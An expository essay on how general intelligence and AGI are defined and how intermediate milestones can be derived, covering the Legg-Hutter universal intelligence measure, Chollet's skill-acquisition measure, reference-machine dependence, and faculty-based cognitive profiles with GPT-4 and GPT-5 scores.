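# Defining general intelligence and deriving intermediate milestones from the definition

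## What a definition of general intelligence is for, and what counts as an intermediate milestone

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of problem, including new ones. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what this requires, and some deny that any such single ability exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that has general intelligence. Most people who use the term judge such a system against human beings, but they agree on little else.

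In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can check the claims without a definition that fixes in advance what evidence would count for or against them. A definition also specifies what to measure while general intelligence is still far off. An *intermediate milestone* is an observable result short of general intelligence that someone offers as a sign of a system's progress, and describing that progress requires a definition of the goal.

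### Narrow and general ability

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but its ability was narrow, meaning it was confined to one kind of problem. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would have adjusted and kept playing well, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers rewrote it.

How well a system performs is separate from how general it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues from this that AGI arrived with the language models several years ago. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole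 internet first. Agüera y Arcas is considering the range of tasks a system can attempt, while Bach is considering how much experience it needs before it can do them.

Others doubt that general intelligence exists. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, no machine or person could meet an all-or-nothing definition of generality, though it would still make sense to call one system more general than another.

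### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland that warned of a new arms race. Gubrud wanted a name for AI that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

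Gubrud's usage did not spread. The term caught on through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their provisional title was "Real AI". He knew this was too controversial, so he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor" from psychology, but he already saw a difficulty with "general", because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

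The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This emphasis on learning work for which nobody had prepared the system already differs from Gubrud's emphasis on replacing people at existing work.

The meaning of AGI has kept changing since. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term became popular as a protest against projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. Later, as robots continued to struggle with handling objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is an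 easier target. Musser reports that many people now also use the term to mean superintelligence, which is a harder one.

### Definition, operational definition and test

A *definition* states what general intelligence is. An *operational definition* is a procedure for determining whether, or how far, something meets that definition. A *test* is a specific set of tasks, with conditions and a marking scheme, that someone can give to a system. People often treat the three as interchangeable, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows the consequences.

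From 2019, Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology on terms that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies tried to specify when that would happen. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but gave no procedure for determining when it had been achieved. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, a 2023 agreement set the threshold as OpenAI having systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress",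 which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

The profit criterion departed from the charter. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow, popular product, while a generally intelligent system that its makers gave away would earn nothing. The criterion was also harder to apply than its concrete wording suggests, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, and somebody would still have had to judge what a system could earn. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that such a clause changes both organisations' incentives even while the technology stays the same, so the threshold mattered whether or not it tracked intelligence.

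The psychologist Edwin Boring instead defined intelligence as what the tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this definition as well defined, easy to apply, and strongly correlated with things like academic achievement. However, that correlation holds for people and would have to be shown separately for machines. Boring offered the definition only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

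Even a definition that sounds operational can leave choices unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fourth might be which system is being assessed. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. As the AGI Society remarked, having abilities spread across several systems does not make them Astra's abilities.

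The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones used six families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and under the economic family it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The sixth position does not allow yes-or-no answers. The disagreement among these results is harder to dismiss than the individual results, which deserve little weight today because one person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

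### Thresholds and degrees

A *threshold* definition, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, is either met or not met. A *graded* definition allows degrees, as with Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which run from "No AI" to "Superhuman".

Anyone can turn a graded definition into a threshold by picking a point on its scale, but turning a threshold into a graded definition requires new decisions. Suppose one system outperforms people at a tenth of all economically valuable work and is hopeless at the rest, while another comes close to human performance at everything but never exceeds it. Neither system meets the charter definition, which includes no rule for deciding which is nearer. A graded definition needs such a rule, and may need several scales to provide it.

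Thresholds are useful for contracts, laws and surveys that ask for a date, because these need an event that either has or has not happened. But small changes in a threshold's wording can move its expected date a long way. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date for even odds of fully automated labour was 2116. The forecasts are old, but the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding thresholds is still instructive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly advises decision-makers to think of AGI as a family of related concepts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, although OpenAI's largest partnership then depended on there being such a moment.

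### The basic terms of measurement

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. Using professional mathematicians instead would raise the bar for "human level" in mathematics, even with no change in the machine.

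*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A bar exam may work well enough for people, because those who pass it tend to have the other abilities that legal work requires. Mitchell objects to giving such exams to machines, arguing that a machine with the same score may have none of those other abilities.

*Contamination* occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The system may then score highly by recalling the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private, held-out test sets and an independent party to audit the results.

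A benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, is *saturated* when the top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of its scores, across all models released around a given date, approaches zero. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a better model could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher.

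The *g factor* goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. It is the single statistical factor that explains much of this correlation, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists have not settled whether it also corresponds to a single mental capacity that causes the correlation.

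If AI models had a strong g factor, meaning that all their abilities rose together, almost any hard test would serve as a milestone. Krakauer treated AI models as the test-takers and found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Some of this is because early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, and some may come from overlapping training data. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, which is too few to prove a change. Still, it would be rash to assume that progress on one kind of task carries over to the rest.

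### Four requirements on a milestone

A useful intermediate milestone must be observable before general intelligence arrives and have a defensible place in the order of milestones. A system must not be able to reach it through a narrow shortcut, and reaching it must give some information about how far away general intelligence still is.

"AI can do most economically valuable work" gives no observable sign of progress until it is achieved. A researcher could instead draw a random sample of open tickets (bug reports and requests) from public software projects and count how often the maintainers accept an AI system's fix. If the share rose from 3% one year to 20% the next, anyone could follow the change.

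Milestones are hard to put in order because difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. This is known as Moravec's paradox, from 1988. For example, computers can do complex mathematics, but most robots cannot fold laundry. If laundry were an early milestone and mathematics a late one, machines would reach the late one without having reached the early one. Task length gives a better order. A software job that takes a skilled person a week usually contains many hour-long jobs, together with the planning that connects them, so a system that can do the week-long job should also manage the hour-long ones. This argument holds only where tasks are long because they are complex, so it doesn't apply to a week spent correcting spelling mistakes.

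Milestones that consist of a single first are prone to being met by shortcuts. In 1984, a program called Racter became the author of a published book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. This met the milestone "an AI writes a book that a publisher accepts", but it meant very little, because the book was interesting only because a program wrote it. A success rate over many varied cases is much harder to reach by a fluke.

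Astra's results illustrate the difficulty of judging how far a system is from general intelligence. The AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Someone who used advanced mathematics as the milestone would have seen Astra nearly reach it, but would have learned little about how far it still had to go with ordinary software. Estimating what is missing requires a list of what general intelligence includes, which only a definition can provide.

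These requirements conflict. Artificial tasks are easy to observe and score, but they are easier to pass with shortcuts than real work is. Real work, however, changes as machines take it over. Once AI systems can fix a certain kind of software ticket, people will use them for it, leaving open only the tickets the systems cannot handle. The success rate could then stay flat even as the systems improve. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists among the desirable properties of a test that it be valid, be quick to perform, cover everything from low intelligence to superintelligence, and need no revision as technology changes. The last is especially hard to achieve because tests saturate.

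### The order of the work

Defining general intelligence and deriving usable milestones from the definition takes six steps. The first is to choose the definition, because its hidden choices affect every later step. Second, the designer derives tests from the definition rather than from existing benchmarks. Third, the scoring rule should be set before any results come in, so that its author can't adjust it to favour a particular system. Fourth, someone runs the tests with a stated human baseline and a stated *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps. The fifth step is to check whether contamination or a shortcut produced the scores, and whether a pass reflects the ability the test is named for. Only then can the results be used to forecast when later milestones will be reached or to decide what to fund, permit or forbid.

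## Defining general intelligence by reasoning and the learning of new skills

A definition of general intelligence must specify which problems count and whether it matters how a system became good at them. Two mathematical definitions differ on both points. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count every problem that a computer could pose and judge a system only by its results. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts the problems that people can learn to solve and judges a system by how little knowledge and practice it needs to solve them.

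### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and concluded that most amount to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. An *environment* is whatever responds to those actions. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent has to guess the number of heads before they settle, keeping both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent is given rewards instead of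 instructions because a machine may not understand language, just as a dog can't understand an explanation of a trick.

The score of an agent is a sum over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence, and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment, and the weight halves with every extra bit of complexity.

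There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. A test-taker who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

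Suppose only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, so it scores 0.125. Agent B earns 0.5 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, so it scores 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.094. B earns more total reward and earns some in both environments, but A scores higher because the two-bit difference gives the simpler environment four times the weight. B would have to earn 0.75 in the simpler environment to match A. An agent that earned 1 in the more complex environment and 0 in the simpler one would score about 0.031.

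Over the full set of environments, this weighting gives specialists low scores. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A learner that remembers two steps back ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights them by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is unclear where people belong on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter think it possible that a person would not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

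### Approximating a number that nobody can compute

No program can compute K in general. Being certain that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general procedure can identify which ones.

Legg and Hutter accept this, and defend it by comparison with randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for a long list of them. If they had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would be random by definition. So it is better to keep the definition separate from the tests and work on improving the tests.

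Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided computing K by generating environments at random. When a program's bits are chosen at random, each extra bit halves the chance of producing that program. Short programs therefore appear more often, in the proportion the weighting requires, and a plain average over the sample can replace the weighted sum. The programs were in BF, a language with eight basic symbols. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one turn, which excluded those that never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

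They tried the test on six kinds of agent, most of them with 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. Three versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning from rewards) came next, followed by an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes, and finally the random agent. Researchers would have predicted this order. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter runs because its elaborate model of the world takes a long time to learn, but its score rose steadily as it searched more before each move. AIQ can therefore measure gradual improvement, which is necessary for deriving milestones from it.

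It is less clear what the improvement means for people's purposes. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the very shortest programs uninteresting and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible. They did not test people, but Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did, in a related test with small, randomly structured environments. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than basic Q-learning, and suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms. They may well be right, but if a few lines of code can score as well as a person, the scale is a poor guide to how far a machine is from human ability.

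The C-test, an older related test that José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, is closer to what people find natural. It consists of letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), graded by a computable measure of complexity that includes a program's running time as well as its length. People who took it got plausible results. But the test-taker only completes patterns and never has to explore or act, and finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test for "supraintelligence" with language models as its point of reference.

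### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Lisp, for example, is built around lists, so environments that involve lists have short programs in Lisp and carry more weight. In Prolog, environments with logical rules have this advantage. The *reference machine* is the idealised computer, in effect the programming language, used to measure K, and the formula does not specify which one to use.

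The choice of universal machine can easily reverse a ranking of agents. If another language made the first environment in the example above 5 bits long and the second 3 bits, agent A would score 0.031 and agent B 0.141. The standard reply is that the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the usual attitude in the field, whose theorems hold for every universal machine.

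*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. One example involves AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other leads to full reward for ever. On this machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Another reference machine puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently punishes any departure from a prescribed behaviour, so an agent that follows that behaviour scores close to the maximum. The behaviour can be anything a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent,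 is "entirely subjective".

This problem is specific to agents that act. A program that only predicts a sequence can recover from bad initial assumptions, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. An agent that initially assumes any deviation is disastrous never deviates, so it never receives the evidence that would correct the assumption.

One response is that these machines are contrived, and that any simple, ordinary one would do. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness made small changes to their version of BF, such as using from 2 to 20 tape symbols, and got qualitatively the same results. This is mild support at best because, as they point out, they tried only one language.

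It is also hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by examining how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution he sought does not exist. One could require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would have to choose that machine. A short translator in only one direction would not be enough. By Leike and Hutter's formula, a machine can make AIXI follow a prescribed behaviour whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the possible reward, yet need at most ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

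*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests that a good reference machine should be symmetric. The paired runs in AIQ show why this might help. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both runs, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. An agent that does nothing then scores zero instead of near the top. Symmetry removes this absurd result, but it does not determine the relative weights of different kinds of environment. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still discusses dependence on the reference machine as an open issue for the theory of prediction behind the measure.

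A score can still have some value despite this objection, but it means little until someone names the machine. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing which problems matter most, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Some would prefer to make that choice on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own difficulty weight, so the measure can be computed once someone has drawn up the list.

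Universal intelligence is a very fine-grained measure that gives any system a score between 0 and 1, and any increase in the score is progress. But its weights, like K and the reference machine, make it hard to use for milestones. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a system could improve enormously at most of the things people want from AI with no visible change in its score. Testing environments in order of complexity would not produce a series of milestones either, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does.

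### Skill and intelligence

The measure also does not account for where an agent's ability came from. Leike and Hutter prove that a program that looks up AIXI's early actions in a stored table, then repeats a single action forever, can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if the table is long enough. This is not a problem for Legg and Hutter, who say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, but by Chollet's definition such a program has skill and no intelligence.

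Chollet defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers knew about in advance. Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, along with a good action for each, and always takes the action for the closest match. With enough stored situations it will play well, but it has almost no ability to deal with anything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and probably has the general ability to learn other things too. The skill of the chess computer Deep Blue instead reflected the intelligence of its engineers.

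The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. The learner might be an algorithm that trains neural networks, and its product, which Chollet calls a *skill program*, might be the trained network for one game. During training, the learner encounters situations, receives feedback and revises its program. The program is then frozen and tested on new situations. The score also depends on three other quantities, each expressed relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

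*Priors* are the share of that solution that the learner already contains when training starts. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts. *Experience* is the sum of the relevant, new information that the learner receives at each step of training. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the remaining ninety add nothing to its total, but all hundred count against a slow learner that needs them.

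*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing given the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples. (Chollet's verbal definition refers to the share "explained" by these, but his formula gives the share left unexplained.) Suppose the training data label the point −0.75 "false" and the point 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". If the next point is −0.1 and is labeled "true", this rule fails, while a longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. When the simplest rule that fits the training data also works on later data, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task provides no evidence about intelligence.

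For a single task, the formula in simplified form is:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version multiplies this by the value the tester puts on the task, then averages over possible courses of training and all tasks in a chosen scope. The table applies the simplified formula to two imaginary learners, C and D, who face the same generalization difficulty.

| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
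|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| D after more practice | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank C and D equal at first, and D ahead after its extra practice. Under Chollet's formula, C is three times as intelligent as D at first, and D's extra practice widens the gap. If D's developers had built in the whole solution, its priors would be 1, the generalization difficulty would be 0, and D would score 0 even if it performed perfectly.

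One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to learning skills efficiently, but grants that such learning is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already rejected efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. But their argument concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet's formula measures information. He mentions computing time and energy only as possible additions, although the later ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of his work, do treat computing cost as part of the result, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data.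 The main difference between the two definitions is that Chollet's counts built-in knowledge against an agent and Legg and Hutter's does not.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also accepts that performance is the right measure when people only want a system to do a particular task, such as translating French, and have no reason to care how it learned to do so.

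### Core knowledge and the human frame of reference

Measuring a system's priors exactly is impractical, so Chollet proposes to hold them constant. A test should list the knowledge it assumes, use only tasks that need nothing more, and compare only systems that start from a similar base. For the list he turns to the theory of *core knowledge* in developmental psychology, which Vahdati and colleagues trace to Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that human beings are born with four sets of assumptions:

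- The world contains objects, which hold together as they move, do not pop in or out of existence, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

Everything people have to learn is excluded, including language, the meaning of an arrow, the concept of a cat and the rules of chess.

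Chollet deliberately ties the measure to human beings through these choices. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. A method can beat chance only by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others, and human assumptions suit the problems that human ancestors faced. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but much worse at finding the longest one. They are excellent at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, far worse in three and helpless in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, although human bodies evolved for none of these, but could not function on the surface of Venus.

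So he rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale: "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." The choice of tasks does at least as much to make the measure human as the list of priors, since other primates share much of core knowledge. A tester interested in human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks that mean nothing to people, so a machine that was brilliant only at those tasks would score zero.

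A machine with fewer priors than a human is at a disadvantage on such a test, and one with more should not take it. It is hard to tell whether a language model has more, because anything relevant it absorbed from its training text before meeting a new task counts as a prior, and nobody knows how to measure how much that is. Joscha Bach makes the same point informally when he complains about training on the whole internet. The list of human priors is also uncertain, since psychologists are still working out what infants know at birth.

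Chollet's definition provides a formula that gives a continuous score for efficiency, and a scale of novelty. The scale runs from new situations within a familiar task, through new tasks of a broadly familiar kind, to tasks unlike anything the system or its developers have met. In his sketch for the video game Dota 2, evaluators would train a system on 16 of the game's characters, then measure how much practice it needs to master characters it has never played. A harder step would be to measure how much practice it needs to learn a different game of the same type, such as League of Legends. Steps like these are observable and sensibly ordered, and a system cannot pass them by memorising play as long as the developers do not know the new characters or games in advance.

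Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it requires the length of the shortest solution to every task, which is another Kolmogorov complexity. It also assumes a fixed reference machine, as theirs does. Chollet says that the scope and the value of each task are subjective. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses the number of actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game to represent experience. The formula's denominator also includes prior knowledge, which the action count doesn't measure. A system may therefore need few actions because it learns fast or because it already knew a great deal about games.

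## Defining general intelligence by faculties such as perception and memory

Chollet's formula produces a single number for how efficiently a system acquires skill. Other researchers describe intelligence as a collection of *cognitive faculties*, broad mental abilities such as perception, memory and reasoning that can be tested separately. On this view, a machine has general intelligence when it has every faculty that people have, at a human level. Its separate scores on these faculties form its *cognitive profile*, and researchers can set milestones for each one.

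Two groups have developed this idea for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of faculties from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists based on test scores. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also drew on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients for their list.

### Deriving abilities from test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with many *narrow abilities* at the bottom, such as finding the rule behind a pattern or remembering which name goes with which face. A much smaller number of *broad abilities*, such as visual processing, are above them. In Carroll's version, the g factor is at the top.

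Psychologists derived this hierarchy using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few unobserved quantities, or *factors*, that could explain the correlations between many test scores. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), and so do the two spatial tests. But each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3.

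In the simplest model, two tests that depend on the same factor have a correlation equal to the product of their *loadings*, which express how strongly each test depends on the factor. If both verbal tests have a loading of 0.84 on a verbal factor, their correlation is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. A spatial factor explains the correlation between the two spatial tests in the same way. The correlation of 0.3 between verbal and spatial tests requires the two factors to correlate at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A more general factor above both of them, g, could explain this correlation.

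CHC theory combines more than a century of such analyses. By the 2000s, the designers of almost all major one-on-one intelligence tests were following it, explicitly or implicitly, so Hendrycks and colleagues have many existing tests to adapt.

The theory has critics within psychology, and *A Definition of AGI* cites a 2019 paper by two of them, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Critics object that the theory explains little, since naming a factor doesn't show what happens in the mind, and that it makes no testable predictions. They also think it is too closely tied to one set of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson. Kevin McGrew, who merged Carroll's theory with Cattell and Horn's in 1997, co-wrote both the Woodcock-Johnson tests and *A Definition of AGI*. Even the founders disagreed about g, which Carroll accepted and Horn rejected. If g accounts for most of the differences between people, a profile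 of separate scores adds little to a single overall score.

The more serious limitation for judging machines is that factor analysis can only find abilities that vary from person to person. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in the correlations, however essential it was. A list of abilities found this way may therefore leave out things that all people can do and a machine can't.

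### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a single well-educated adult, not those of all educated people combined. They leave out physical skills in order to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They also leave out economic value, noting that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

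Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence operationally using ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". The domains consist of task descriptions with examples, often with a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, so the definition should saturate more slowly than a fixed set of questions, although two graders may reach different totals. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

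| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several packs | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover a card-sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" | 0% | 7% |
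| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
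| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Thirteen came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, and ten from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. The two models scored the same on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. The resulting profile is *jagged*, with full marks for GPT-5 in mathematics and none for remembering what a user had told it two days earlier.

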